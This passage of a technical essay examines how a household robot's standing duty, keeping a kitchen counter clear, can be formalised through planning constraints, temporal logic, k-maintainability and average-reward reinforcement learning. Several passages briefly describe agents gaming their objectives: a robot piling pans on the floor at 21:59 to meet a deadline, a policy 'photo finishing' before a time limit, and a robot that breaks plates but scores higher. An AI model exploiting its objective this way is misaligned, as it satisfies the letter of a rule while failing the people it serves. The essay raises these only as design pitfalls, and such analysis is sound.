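In PDDL3, the penalty depends on how many preferences the plan violates, not on how badly it violates each one. If the ten-minute rule is one preference for the whole day, the robot gets one violation whether it is one minute late once or ignores the counter from noon onwards. Gerevini and Long get a finer count in an example about tourists. One preference that all tourists visit Paris is violated once, however many stay away, while a separate preference for each tourist gives one violation for each one who stays away. A designer could likewise divide the day from 08:00 to 22:00 into fourteen hourly slots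 and write one preference for the clutter that first appears in each. The counter day, with cooking not exempted, has one violation out of fourteen, and a day with late clean-ups in four different hours has four. The hourly slots are arbitrary, and with two-hour slots the day with four violations might have only two.

### Logic for traces that end

Linear temporal logic was designed for infinite sequences of states, but a plan produces a finite one. In *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, Bauer and Haslum examine the usual solution, which is to repeat the plan's last state forever. They call this the infinite extension and trace it to the work of Bacchus and Kabanza. They think it reasonable because it follows from the classical assumption that only the plan's actions change the world.

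The infinite extension has odd results for duties. It makes the final-state goal "counter clear" equivalent to ◇□m, or "at some point the counter becomes clear and stays clear from then on". A planner that solves "clear the counter" therefore appears to have solved much of "keep the counter clear" with no extra work. In its model, the second robot's counter is clear at 08:06 and stays clear forever.

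The reactive formula of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, □(¬m → ◇m), becomes weaker in a similar way. It requires that whenever m is false, m is eventually true again. On a finite trace, this holds exactly when m is true in the last state, because a counter that is clear at the end has been cleared after every earlier mess, while a mess in the last state is never cleared. The formula then means the same as "at end". The time limit in "always-within" prevents this, which is another reason why a duty needs one.

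Some reasonable descriptions of household life cannot be satisfied by any finite trace. Bauer and Haslum give a pair of PDDL3 constraints that require p to be followed at some point by not-p, and not-p by p. If p is "the counter is clear", the pair describes a kitchen in regular use, where people keep cluttering the counter and the robot keeps clearing it. No finite plan satisfies both constraints, because whichever state comes last still needs its opposite to follow.

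Bauer and Haslum describe a stricter test, from research on checking programs while they run, that accepts a plan only if the goal is certain to be true whatever happens after the last state. At 08:06, "sometime clear" passes, because no later event can undo it. "Always clear from 08:06" and the ten-minute rule do not pass, because somebody may put a cup down at 08:07. No finite plan could pass this test for an open-ended duty. If the rule covers only 08:00 to 22:00 and excuses clutter in the last ten minutes, a trace that reaches 22:00 can pass, because later events don't affect the result. The duty therefore needs a time window for logical reasons as well as for the household's convenience.

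### Turning a condition on the trace into a final-state goal

Many of the fastest planners use heuristic search, which estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the promising ones first. These planners are built for final-state goals. *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* notes that the planners that accepted temporally extended goals at the time could not use heuristic search. It therefore translates the problem into a classical one, which researchers call compiling the constraints away.

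Suppose a robot must prepare a joint of meat on the counter and put it in the oven. The family adds the rule "if raw meat has been on the counter, somebody wipes the counter afterwards." A final-state goal cannot express this rule, because once the meat is in the oven, a counter that has had meat on it may look the same as one that has not. The compiler in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a made-up fact to the state, called hold, which records whether the rule is satisfied so far.

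| Step | Meat on counter | Counter wiped | hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | True |
| Robot puts the meat on the counter | Yes | No | False |
| Robot moves the meat to the oven | No | No | False |
| Robot wipes the counter | No | Yes | True |

The compiler changes the actions so that any action that puts meat on an unwiped counter makes *hold* false, and any action that leaves the counter wiped makes it true. It then changes the goal from "meat in the oven" to "meat in the oven and *hold*". The plan with only the first two actions no longer reaches the goal, so an ordinary planner adds the wiping without any representation of time.

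"Always" constraints need no extra fact. The compiler adds a condition to each action that prevents the planner from using it when it would break the constraint. If the rule is that oven gloves are never on the hob, the planner cannot put them there. If the constraint is already false at the start, the compiler reports that the problem has no solution before the planner runs, as it would for "counter always clear" at 08:00 with three items in view. For "at-most-once", the compiler uses another made-up fact, seen, which records whether the condition has ever been true.

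Bonassi and colleagues prove that the translated problem has a solution exactly when the original has one. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, their method solved 311 of 416 test problems, and the best of five rival systems solved 235. It did poorly on one group of 98 problems, where it solved 22 and a rival solved 58. The compiler can be slow because it first writes out a separate copy of every action for every combination of objects. In a kitchen with 40 movable objects and 10 places to put them, "move this from here to there" alone becomes 40 × 10 × 9 = 3,600 actions. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, built two compilers that skip this step and produce much shorter problem descriptions, while planning remains competitive.

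When a duty has a fixed window, compilation makes a maintenance goal more like an achievement goal. Once the state includes a record of what has happened, "the robot kept the rule all day" becomes a condition on the state at 22:00, which the robot can achieve in the same sense as it achieves an empty worktop. The record may need to include actions, because different series of actions can produce the same series of states, and a record of states alone may not show who cleared the counter. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (2022) applies the PDDL3 operators to actions rather than states, which allows a rule such as "the robot wipes the counter at least once". A counter wiped only by a parent would not satisfy this rule.

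Neither set of compilers handles the ten-minute rule directly. Both deal with the constraints that contain no numbers, and Bonassi and colleagues leave timed constraints to future work. Bauer and Haslum show how to express such a rule when time moves in equal steps. With one-minute steps, "clear within ten minutes" means "clear now, or at the next step, or at the one after", and so on up to the tenth step, eleven alternatives in all. Translators for full temporal logic can accept that formula, although the machinery for checking such formulas can grow exponentially with their length.

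### Never disturbing, and putting back

The operators so far concern the condition of the world, whoever changed it. Weld and Etzioni wanted something narrower, a robot that does no harm while it carries out orders. One of their examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. They defined two constraints:

- dont-disturb(C): if C was true at the start, C is true after every action in the plan.
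- restore(C): if C was true at the start, C is true when the plan ends, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

Suppose somebody asks the kitchen robot at 10:00 to unpack the shopping, and C is "this spot on the counter is clear", applied to each spot separately. Under dont-disturb, the robot may never put a bag on a clear spot, so it must unpack on the floor or refuse. Under restore, it may cover the counter with bags as long as it has put everything away by the end.

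A user's goal also overrides restore but not dont-disturb. If somebody says "leave the cake on the counter", a robot under restore leaves it there, while a robot under dont-disturb declines. Restore is the better choice for a counter. Dont-disturb suits conditions where even a brief violation is a disaster, as in the paper's example of deleting files that have no backup.

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan in two stages. It first plans for the user's goal, ignoring mess. It then adds a goal to undo each effect that breaks a restore constraint, including effects of the cleaning actions, because wiping crumbs off a worktop can put them on the floor. If it cannot find a way to undo some piece of mess, it drops that clean-up goal. It can therefore produce an untidy plan when a tidy one was possible. If the first-stage plan is to chop beetroot straight on a pale worktop, the stain may be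 impossible to remove, and the planner does not go back to choose a chopping board. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this failure in the cases they investigated. They think tidiness is often easy in kitchens because a few actions will clean up most messes.

Both constraints are relative to the state in which the robot received its order, and neither requires it to clean up after anyone else. On the counter day, a robot with only these two constraints could stand still from 08:00 to 22:00, with three items on the counter and then five, and violate neither, because it put none of them there. A duty to put back what it moved is much smaller than a duty to keep the counter clear, and it has a much clearer end.

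Weld and Etzioni consider extending the constraints to messes made by other people by specifying whose actions they cover, up to "everyone", but they find several problems. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it may undo something they want. It must be able to tell when a person has finished, or it will tidy up while they are still working, for instance in the middle of cooking. They expect people to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for problems to fix.

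### Timetables and triggers

The most common way to cut a duty into finite jobs is to set a timetable, which requires no formal logic. Instead of telling the robot to "keep the counter clear", somebody tells it to "clear the counter at 08:00, 13:00 and 20:00". Each clear-up is an achievement goal with an obvious end. If the work takes as long as it did before, the robot finishes at 08:06, 13:10 and 20:05, and has completed all three jobs.

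The results are worse for the counter. Lunch things that arrived at 12:00 stay for 70 minutes, until 13:10, and pans that the cook left at 19:00 stay until 20:05. The ten-minute rule is broken twice that day, even with cooking exempted, although the robot did everything on its list. More frequent jobs shorten the delay, but they require more trips to a counter that is usually already clear.

A trigger rule, such as "if somebody leaves a mug out, put it back," avoids the wasted trips. Kabanza and Thiébaux (2005), in *Search control in planning for temporally extended goals*, describe goals of this form, in which the agent must achieve a condition whenever a certain fact becomes true. Such a goal produces a series of ordinary goals during execution, sometimes in a cycle. Yoo and colleagues gave their robot standing instructions of the same form.

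The trigger for a job can be an event ("when somebody puts something on the counter") or a state ("when something is on the counter"). At 08:00 the three items are already there, so a robot with the event rule ignores them. If the robot drops a mug back on the counter at 12:04, the event rule may not fire again, because nobody else has put anything down. The state rule handles both cases but fires too often. A robot that checks one camera image per second would detect the lunch things 600 times between 12:00 and 12:10, and it must recognise that all 600 detections belong to the same job.

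*P^3* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system that uses both timetables and triggers. (This is a different group from the one that tested navigation with a STOP action.) The system handles passive tasks from a user's instructions, scheduled tasks from a timer, and active tasks from the robot's own observations. A camera module runs continuously, and when it detects an event such as a door left open, it proposes a task such as closing the door. A language model ranks the tasks that are ready to run, and the robot can interrupt one task for a more urgent one and resume the first afterwards.

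One test instruction was to bring the medicine box to the office every day at 11:00. The timer starts the task, the robot picks up the box, drives to the office and puts it down, and the camera module confirms that it is there. The robot succeeded in all 14 trials with one language model as planner and in 13 with another. It also picked up waste paper from a table without any instruction in 12 of 14 trials with the first model and 11 with the second. The hardest test combined a knocked-over cup, a timed weather report and several user requests, and the robot completed it in only 5 of 14 trials with the first model and 6 with the second.

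Zhou and colleagues cleared the system's memory before each trial, so each one tested a single delivery and gives little evidence about how the robot would handle the words "every day". They did not test whether it would still bring the box on the fortieth morning, after restarts and changes to its task list. Succeeding 13 times in 14 is a good rate for a one-off job, but for a daily medicine delivery it would mean a missed day about every two weeks.

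Triggers add another source of error, because the robot has to decide whether there is a job to do. Zhou and colleagues tested existing vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on photographs of rooms. The model with the best overall score correctly proposed no task in 74.6% of the tidy rooms but invented tasks in the rest. On rooms with misplaced items, it earned 55% of the available marks. Another model was better at finding misplaced items but invented tasks in nearly two thirds of the tidy rooms. A robot that used a trigger rule with a model like these would leave some mugs out and move some things that were already in the right place.

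### The window, the tolerance and the gaps

The planning view has several advantages over the release view. Each job has an end that the robot and the user can both recognise. A designer can check a plan against its goal before the robot moves, and can test whether the goal is satisfiable. Bauer and Haslum show that the difficulty of this test depends only on the size of the goal formula, though it can be computationally hard in the worst case. With a window from 08:00 to 22:00 and a tolerance of ten minutes, two people with the same record would agree on whether the robot kept the counter clear that day.

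They would agree because somebody chose the 08:00, the 22:00, the ten minutes and the exemption for cooking, none of which comes from the instruction. The person who said "keep the counter clear" probably had no number in mind. A cup left out for three minutes may annoy them when guests are due, while one left out for an hour on a Sunday may not. If the designer picks the numbers, the verdict shows exactly whether the designer's rule was met, but only roughly whether the person got what they wanted. The release view also requires somebody to choose S, as a defender of the planning view can point out, but that is one choice, and the planning view requires at least three.

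Dividing a duty into finite jobs can also hide the fact that it is ongoing. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, every task in the list is finite, but the timer and camera module that produce the tasks run all the time. If someone deletes the 11:00 entry from the timer, every job the robot has started is still complete, but the medicine stops coming. The ongoing part of the duty has moved from the robot's goals to the timer and camera module that create them. These still need a release condition, because a rule like "if somebody leaves a mug out, put it back" is as open-ended as "keep the counter clear".

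Between jobs, the robot has no duty to do anything. Zhou and colleagues give "monitor the patient's temperature hourly" as an example of a scheduled task. A robot that takes readings at 10:00 and 11:00 has completed this task even if a fever starts at 10:01 and nobody notices for 59 minutes. Hourly readings may be what a doctor wants, since they are a normal medical instruction and someone qualified chose the interval, but they are a poor way to carry out the instruction "keep an eye on him".

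The same is true after the last state. A plan for 08:00 to 22:00 gives the robot no reason to consider what happens at 22:01 or to make the next morning easier. The robot could satisfy the rule by stacking every dirty pan on the floor at 21:59. A nightly gap does no harm for a counter, but it would for a freezer door, because food also thaws at night. The freezer's windows would have to be continuous, each starting when the previous one ended. Some person or program would then have to make sure there was always a next window, and would have the duty that the windows were meant to replace.

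## The view that a duty is judged by performance over time

Someone who gives a robot a standing duty, such as keeping a counter clear, may care less about when the duty counts as finished than about how well the robot keeps it. One measure, from agent research and control theory, is whether the robot can restore the maintained condition from any situation that may arise, and in how many steps. Another, from reinforcement learning, is how much reward the robot earns per minute, which for a counter can be the share of the time that it is clear. Neither measure requires a moment at which the duty is finished.

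### Why a busy counter never settles

Planners assume that the last state repeats forever, so "clear the counter" becomes ◇□m, meaning that the counter is clear at some point and stays clear from then on. In a kitchen with people in it, the robot cannot make this true, because the messes would have to stop eventually, and that depends on the family. If the family moved out, the formula would become true, but the robot would deserve no credit.

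A weaker formula, □◇m, requires only that the counter is clear again and again, and is equivalent to the reactive formula of van Riemsdijk and colleagues. Baral, Eiter and colleagues argue in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* that even this is often too strong. Their examples are a cleaner whom people keep sending away because the room is always in use, and a customer service agent who answers messages diligently while new ones flood in. The room is never clean and the inbox is never empty, so the formula is false in both cases, though few people would blame the cleaner or the agent.

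The formula applies to a sequence of states and does not include who caused each change. A robot that works hard to keep up with a steady stream of cups therefore gets the same result as one that never leaves its charging dock.

Control theorists have a related notion, stabilisability. A condition is stabilisable if some policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) brings it back again and again, whatever outside events occur, without ever reaching a state where nothing more can happen. A busy counter fails this test for the same reason it fails the formula.

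### Restoring the condition when other people pause

In *Maintainability*, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) proposed to solve this by requiring the robot to succeed only when other people leave it alone for long enough. They called this k-maintainability, where k is the number of undisturbed steps the robot needs. Baral and colleagues developed the idea further.

The definition uses the closure, the set of all states the world can reach from its starting states through the robot's policy and outside events, in any order. A policy k-maintains a condition if, from every state in the closure, following the policy for at most k steps with no outside event reaches a state where the condition holds. If somebody interrupts the robot, the resulting state is also in the closure, so the robot again needs at most k undisturbed steps to reach a state where the condition holds.

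Suppose the counter has room for three items, the robot removes one item per step, and housemates add items one at a time. The day starts with a clear counter. The closure then has four states, with zero, one, two or three items. The robot needs three steps to clear a full counter, so the counter is 3-maintainable. It isn't 2-maintainable, because two steps would leave one item behind and the robot has no faster action.

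The counter remains 3-maintainable even if the housemates never pause. Suppose it holds two items, and each time the robot removes one, somebody adds another. The counter alternates between two items and one, and is never clear. The robot's policy still satisfies the definition, because it would have cleared the counter if the housemates had paused for three steps. The condition is not stabilisable, because the housemates could keep adding items this way under any policy.

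A designer can sometimes get the stronger guarantee by setting a weaker condition. "At most two items on the counter" is stabilisable in this small model because nobody can add anything to a full counter, so the next change must be the robot removing an item. Baral and colleagues make the same point with two storage buffers. New objects arrive in the first, which corresponds to the counter, and the robot moves them to the second, the sink, for processing. If each can hold three objects, the robot can always clear the counter within six undisturbed steps, three to wash what is in a full sink and three to move the counter's objects into it. Emptying both takes up to nine. No policy can guarantee a clear counter if objects keep arriving, but a policy can guarantee that the counter keeps returning to two objects or fewer.

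A condition can also be stabilisable without being maintainable. Suppose someone leaves a laptop on the counter but always takes it away before bed, and the robot may not touch it. The counter keeps becoming clear, but the robot could not clear it alone in any number of steps. Nakamura and colleagues claimed that a stabilisable condition is always maintainable. Baral and colleagues corrected this for cases like the laptop, where the condition can be restored only with the help of an outside event.

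Baral and colleagues also show how to state k-maintainability in temporal logic once the model records whether an outside event caused the latest change. The rule is then "at every moment, within k steps, either somebody has interfered or the counter is clear". The ten-minute rule with its cooking exemption has the same form. A family that boils an egg every nine minutes can follow it without ever clearing the counter, just as the robot can meet its rule without ever clearing the counter if the housemates never pause. This looks like a loophole in a tidiness rule, but it is deliberate in a test of the robot's ability, since the robot should not fail because of what the housemates do.

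The definition doesn't account for probability. If the gripper sometimes drops an item back on the counter, an unlucky robot could drop the same cup any number of times in a row, so the counter is not k-maintainable for any k. Yet a robot whose attempts each succeed 85% of the time, independently of one another, would clear three items within six attempts about 99.4% of the time. A designer with a real gripper would want a probabilistic version of the definition, or would have to treat a dropped cup as an outside event.

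### How much interference a robot can absorb

Nakamura and colleagues relate k to how often outside events happen in the household. If each step takes at most t minutes, a robot with a k-maintaining policy can restore the condition before the next event as long as events are at least k × t minutes apart. In the morning the robot handled three items at two minutes each, so k × t is 6 minutes. At noon it took five minutes an item, so k × t is 15 minutes. The designer can also calculate the k the robot needs from the expected number of events.

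They had software in mind, particularly databases with rules that repair inconsistent records. Such a system can refuse new updates until the repair is complete, but a kitchen robot cannot keep the family out of the kitchen while it works. For the robot, the figure only indicates when it may start to fall behind.

They also define a measure that allows for interruptions, called (k, l)-supportability. A condition has this property if the robot restores it within the next k transitions as long as no more than l of them are outside events. With l = 0, this is the same as k-maintainability. On the three-item counter, each interruption uses up two transitions, one in which somebody adds an item and one in which the robot removes it. The counter is therefore (5, 1)-supportable and (7, 2)-supportable, and in general k must be at least 3 + 2l. At the other extreme, a condition is stabilisable if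 some number of transitions is enough even when all of them may be outside events, and the system never gets stuck.

### Computing a policy

Baral and colleagues give a method that either constructs a k-maintaining policy or reports that none exists. They wrote the problem as a set of Horn clauses, logical formulas that computers can solve quickly, and then extracted a direct algorithm from them. The algorithm calculates how many actions the robot needs to restore the condition from each state, and rules out any state that needs more than k. It also rules out any state from which an outside event could lead to a state already ruled out. If it rules out a starting state, it reports failure. In the remaining states, the robot takes the action with the lowest count.

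For the three-item counter with k = 3, the step counts are one, two and three. None exceeds the limit, so the policy is to remove an item whenever there is one. With k = 2, the algorithm rules out the full counter, which takes three steps to clear. It then rules out the counter with two items, because somebody could add a third, and the counter with one item, because somebody could add a second. Somebody could also add an item to the empty counter, which would lead to a ruled-out state. The empty counter is the starting state, so no policy exists for k = 2.

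Choosing by the lowest count matters because a robot that takes the first action of any plan that works can go in circles. With a cup on the counter, it might plan to move the cup to the table and then to the cupboard. Once the cup is on the table, it might plan to move it back to the counter and then to the cupboard. Nakamura and colleagues' earlier algorithm avoids this by always taking the first action of a shortest path.

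The running time is proportional to k times the size of the problem description if the description lists every state separately. If any finite k will do, the time is proportional to the size of the description alone. But the list can be very long. A kitchen described by 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular cup is on the counter, has 2^40 states, or about 1.1 trillion. Baral and colleagues prove that the problem is EXP-complete when the designer describes states by such facts instead of listing them, which means that every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

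Outside events account for much of this difficulty. The exponential result holds even if k is 1, every action has a predictable effect and there is only one kind of outside event. If k is fixed and there are no outside events, the problem is co-NP-complete, about as hard as checking that a logical formula can never be true.

Baral and colleagues tested their programs on the two-buffer example. With room for 30 objects in each buffer, there are 961 states, and the smallest window for which a policy existed in their tests was 65 steps. The direct algorithm took about 22 minutes to find this on a desktop computer of the time, while the fastest logic program took 18 seconds. They attribute the direct algorithm's slowness to their unoptimised data structures. A kitchen would have many more states than this example.

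### A reward for every clear minute

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward after each action and learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Baral and colleagues set this research aside because nobody knew how to express k-maintainability as a reward. A reward depends on what happens, but k-maintainability depends partly on what would have happened if the housemates had paused.

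Rewarding a robot for a clear counter is easy, though. The robot might get 1 for every minute the counter is clear and 0 for every other minute. The behavior it learns then depends on the period over which it adds up the rewards.

Researchers distinguish episodic tasks, in which the environment returns to an initial state after each attempt, from continuing tasks, which have no such breaks and in which all rewards matter. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) lists inventory management and investment as examples of continuing tasks. It also considers a house-cleaning robot that may choose when to reset, for instance by asking someone to put it back on its charging dock when cables have trapped it. The robot loses some reward for asking, but the rewards after the reset still count. A duty is a continuing task in this sense,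 whereas "clear the counter" is an episodic one.

For a continuing task, the total reward grows without limit, so one cannot rank policies by their totals. The usual alternative is the average reward of a policy π:

r(π) = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here R₁ to R_T are the rewards at each step, E is the expected value, and the limit means that the average is taken over longer and longer runs. With a reward of 1 for each clear minute, r(π) is the long-run share of minutes the counter is clear.

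Nobody can observe an infinite run, so in practice people average performance over a window. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a physical walking robot that learns to go back and forth. The robot's score at time t is the average of r/Δt over the last N steps, where r is the reward for a step and Δt is the step's length in seconds. This gives a reward per second that an observer can follow as the robot learns.

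Because household actions take different lengths of time, the usual way to average their rewards is to divide rewards by durations. According to Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues' *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026), this can give the wrong rate if rewards and durations keep changing, as they might in a home where children grow up and leave more or fewer things lying around. The paper proposes a modified harmonic mean instead.

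Another approach is to discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the agent has to wait for it. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a clear minute at noon counts for about a tenth of a minute (0.99^234) when the robot looks ahead from 08:06. With γ = 0.999, it counts for about four fifths. A robot that discounts heavily has little reason to prepare for lunch.

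### What a time limit teaches

Even when a task has no end, researchers usually train on short runs with a time limit, because frequent fresh starts expose the agent to more situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that these limits can teach the agent the wrong lesson. Many training programs of the time treated the end of a practice run as if the task itself had ended and there were no more reward to come.

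The mistake enters through the way the agent estimates the value of a state. After each step, it normally updates its estimate towards

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

and at a true ending, where nothing can follow, it updates towards the reward alone. Suppose the counter is clear and would stay clear, with 1 point per minute and γ = 0.99. The value of that state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the practice run stops there and the program wrongly treats the stop as an ending, the agent updates towards 1 instead of 100. If the robot has no clock, it can't tell the last minute from any other, so it learns some average of the two and undervalues a clear counter all day.

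Pardo and colleagues' correction, partial-episode bootstrapping, keeps using the estimated value of the next state when a run stops only because of the time limit. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward. With training runs of 200 steps, the corrected agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. They also built a task with no end state, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target and the target then moves. Training runs lasted 50 steps, enough to reach about one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

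If the time limit is part of the task, however, the agent should take account of it. Pardo and colleagues gave some agents the remaining time as an extra input. On Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, such an agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This "photo finish" gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the run had continued, so the best policy for the 300-step task would be a poor one for a task that requires the agent to keep walking.

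A kitchen robot whose duty ends at 22:00 could also learn to neglect what happens after its deadline. If its reward stops at 22:00, it gains nothing from washing the cloth it will need at 08:00 the next day. A designer who wants the robot to prepare for the next day should treat 22:00 as a pause and include the next day's expected reward in the value of the kitchen's state at 22:00.

### Learning with nobody to start again

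Training without resets is much harder than training with them. Wan and colleagues compared four standard algorithms on simulated robots, with ten runs of three million steps for each combination. Five of the tasks had no resets. In three of these (swimming, standing up from lying down, and walking on four legs), no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs.

Wan and colleagues then added rare random resets, with a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 at each step. For SAC, one of the four algorithms, the best version with resets raised the margin over random behaviour by 150% or more in each of those three tasks. The simulations suggested two reasons why resets helped. One robot that was supposed to stand up stayed in a low position for a long time and never found the way out, though one existed. The swimming robot kept turning until its front angle had drifted to about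 50 radians, and each new angle looked like a new situation. When the researchers rewrote the angle so that a full turn counted as the same position, three of the algorithms improved several times over.

A robot that learns on duty in a home would face both problems, though the family would help a little. Someone who practises clearing a counter has to clutter it again before the next attempt, and researchers train some robots to undo their own work for this reason. For a robot on duty, the family would clutter the counter again. But the robot could keep a bad habit, such as piling everything in the sink, unless somebody noticed and stepped in.

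Wan and colleagues also compared policies trained on continuing tasks with policies trained on episodic versions of the same tasks. They scored both on the continuing version, where a fall led to a reset and a penalty of 10 points. The policies from continuing training usually earned more reward but also fell more often. On a simulated humanoid, SAC with continuing training learned to run faster even though it fell more, because the extra reward outweighed the penalties. It earned 8.01 per step and fell 163.5 times on average in 10,000 steps, compared with 6.16 per step and 1.4 falls after episodic training.

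The designer chooses the penalty for falling. In a further test, the same humanoid fell 215 times under SAC with a penalty of 1 and about twice with a penalty of 100, while its reward rate, not counting penalties, hardly changed. Higher penalties reduced falls in most of the other cases, though not all. So an average reward is a safe measure of a household duty only if the designer sets a suitable penalty for each kind of lapse. Otherwise, a robot that occasionally broke a plate to clear the counter faster could score higher than a careful one because it kept the counter clear for more minutes.

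Two other results, both on the humanoid, bear on long duties. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which gives more weight to later rewards, cut the algorithms' margin over random behaviour by between 42% and 75%. Adding 100 to every reward, which should not change the best policy, left three of the four algorithms performing worse than random behaviour.

In a continuing task, every state shares a large base value. If the counter is clear 90% of the time, that base is about 90 points with γ = 0.99 and about 900 with γ = 0.999, while a cup that takes five minutes to remove changes the value by about five points. The agent therefore has to learn a small difference on top of a large number. Reward centring removes most of the base by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Wan and colleagues found that it improved or maintained performance for every algorithm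 they tested, though γ still needed tuning on harder tasks.

In this research, "continual" often refers to learning many tasks rather than keeping a condition true over time. *CRoSS* (2026), a continual-learning benchmark, gives simulated robots hundreds of distinct tasks and measures forgetting, transfer and final performance. A robot could do well on it without keeping any condition true for a day.

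### Long runs on real robots

Most tests of real robots are still short. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that most benchmarks last seconds or minutes and that reliability at one timescale does not guarantee it at another. It also cites longer demonstrations, including 13 hours of continuous espresso making and more than two hours of laundry folding in an unfamiliar home, both with a robot model called π*0.6. The espresso run is about as long as the counter day, but making drinks is a series of one-off jobs, and a robot could keep making them while the counter filled with cups. For deployed robots, the survey recommends measuring uptime, exceptions, and interventions per operating hour. These measures suit a duty better than a success rate does, although uptime shows only that the robot was running.

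Researchers have put more effort into automating the reset between attempts than into doing without it. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) explains that in early benchmarks on real robots, a person had to set out the scene before every attempt. A later system, AutoEval, learned a reset policy and a way of recognising success for each task. HALTER, the system the paper describes, goes further by planning a reset for whatever state the robot under test has left behind, including after a failure halfway through. The reset system has something close to a maintenance duty, while the robot under test still does a one-off task from a freshly prepared scene.

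Learning experiments have the same gap. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes protocols that let an agent learn alone for long stretches but still reset it from outside to its initial conditions, so it is unclear how the agent would learn without those resets. The paper also discusses two simulated environments that never restart, Forager and AgarCL. The reported results on AgarCL mainly show that the learning problem is still difficult.

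### The counter day as a score

The first robot's counter was clear from 08:06 to 12:00, from 12:10 to 18:00 and from 19:05 to 22:00. That makes 234 + 350 + 175 = 759 minutes out of 840, or out of 780 if the hour of cooking does not count. The table also includes scores for the robot that stopped at 08:06 and the robot with a timetable, which cleared the counter at 08:00, 13:00 and 20:00. The scores assume that nobody else clears up.

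| Robot | Minutes clear | Share of the day | Share with cooking exempted | Mean time to restore, cooking exempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds all day | 759 | 90.4% | 97.3% | 7 minutes |
| Follows the timetable | 639 | 76.1% | 81.9% | 47 minutes |
| Stops at 08:06 | 234 | 27.9% | 30.0% | Never restores after 12:00 |

The two robots that looked identical at 08:06 get different scores, and the gap widens with time. If nobody else touched the counter for a week of such days, the robot that stopped would have 234 clear minutes out of 5,880, or 4%, and its long-run average is zero. The averages also give partial credit, so the robot with the timetable gets a mediocre score instead of simply failing the ten-minute rule.

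### What each measure misses

An average can hide one long lapse. With cooking exempted, the first robot left the counter cluttered for 21 minutes, in stretches of 6, 10 and 5. A robot with a single 21-minute lapse would have the same score of 97.3%. The difference matters little for cups, but it would matter a lot to someone who asked a robot to watch a toddler near the stairs. A robot that kept up the 97.3% for most of a year and then did nothing for a week, while the counter stayed cluttered, would still average about 95.4%. With the infinite average in the formula, no finite lapse affects the score at all, even one that lasts ten years.

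The average also depends on the household. If each item takes five minutes to remove and one arrives every half hour, the counter is clear 83% of the time. With one item every ten minutes it is clear half the time, and with one every five minutes it is never clear. The robot works just as promptly in all three homes. To compare two robots fairly, testers would have to use the same family or the same script of outside events.

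k-maintainability has the opposite strengths. It doesn't depend on how busy the family is, and it covers the worst state the robot may face, so it rules out an unlimited lapse as long as people leave the robot enough time. But it is satisfied by a counter that is never clear, which is the result the person was trying to avoid. It also ignores how the robot performs on an ordinary day. A robot that always dawdles until the last permitted step has the same k as one that clears most messes in a single step.

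A buyer would learn more from both figures and the longest lapse than from either figure alone. For the first robot, the report would say that it met its duty 97.3% of the time with cooking exempted, that its longest lapse was ten minutes, and that it can always clear the counter within three undisturbed steps. The buyer still has to decide whether this is good enough, since no formula sets the pass mark.

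Neither measure specifies when the robot should stop. A k-maintaining policy has no action for a clear counter, so the robot waits for the next cup. The average-reward formula has no last step. If the robot ignored "that's all for today" and stood by a clear counter until midnight, its share for the day would rise from 90.4% to 91.6%, although nobody wanted the extra two hours. Somebody has to set a separate release condition to end the duty.

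## What a finite observation can settle

At any moment, a robot has seen only the counter's past. On the planning view, an observer can tell from the record whether a duty was met once its time window closes, but on the other two views no state of the counter is enough to tell. All three views can be correct, because the wording of a duty determines whether an observer can ever know for certain if it was met.

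### Which sentences a record can confirm or refute

Logicians call the part of a trace up to the present a prefix. A prefix confirms a sentence if the sentence will be true of the whole trace whatever happens next, and refutes it if the sentence will be false whatever happens next.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines two kinds of property. A safety property means that something bad never happens. Any trace that violates one has an identifiable point after which nothing can undo the violation, such as the moment a pan catches fire. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, and no prefix of a trace rules it out, because the good thing may still happen later. The paper also proves that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property.

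Liveness covers both "the counter is clear at least once" and "the counter is clear again and again", although the first is a one-time task and the second is closer to an ongoing duty. Manna and Pnueli (1990) separate the two in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, which defines four classes by how often the good thing must happen: always (safety), at least once (guarantee), infinitely many times (recurrence), or continuously from some point on (persistence).

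In the table, r is the release, and a lapse means that something has been on the counter for ten minutes with nobody cooking.

| Sentence | Formula | Class | Can a prefix confirm it? | Can a prefix refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually clear | ◇m | Guarantee | Yes, when the counter is first clear | No |
| Always clear | □m | Safety | No | Yes, when the counter is first not clear |
| Again and again clear | □◇m | Recurrence | No | No |
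| Always clear from some time on | ◇□m | Persistence | No | No |
| Clear until released | m U r | Guarantee | Yes, at release | Yes, if it is not clear before release |
| No lapse until released | (no lapse) U r | Guarantee | Yes, at release | Yes, at the first lapse |

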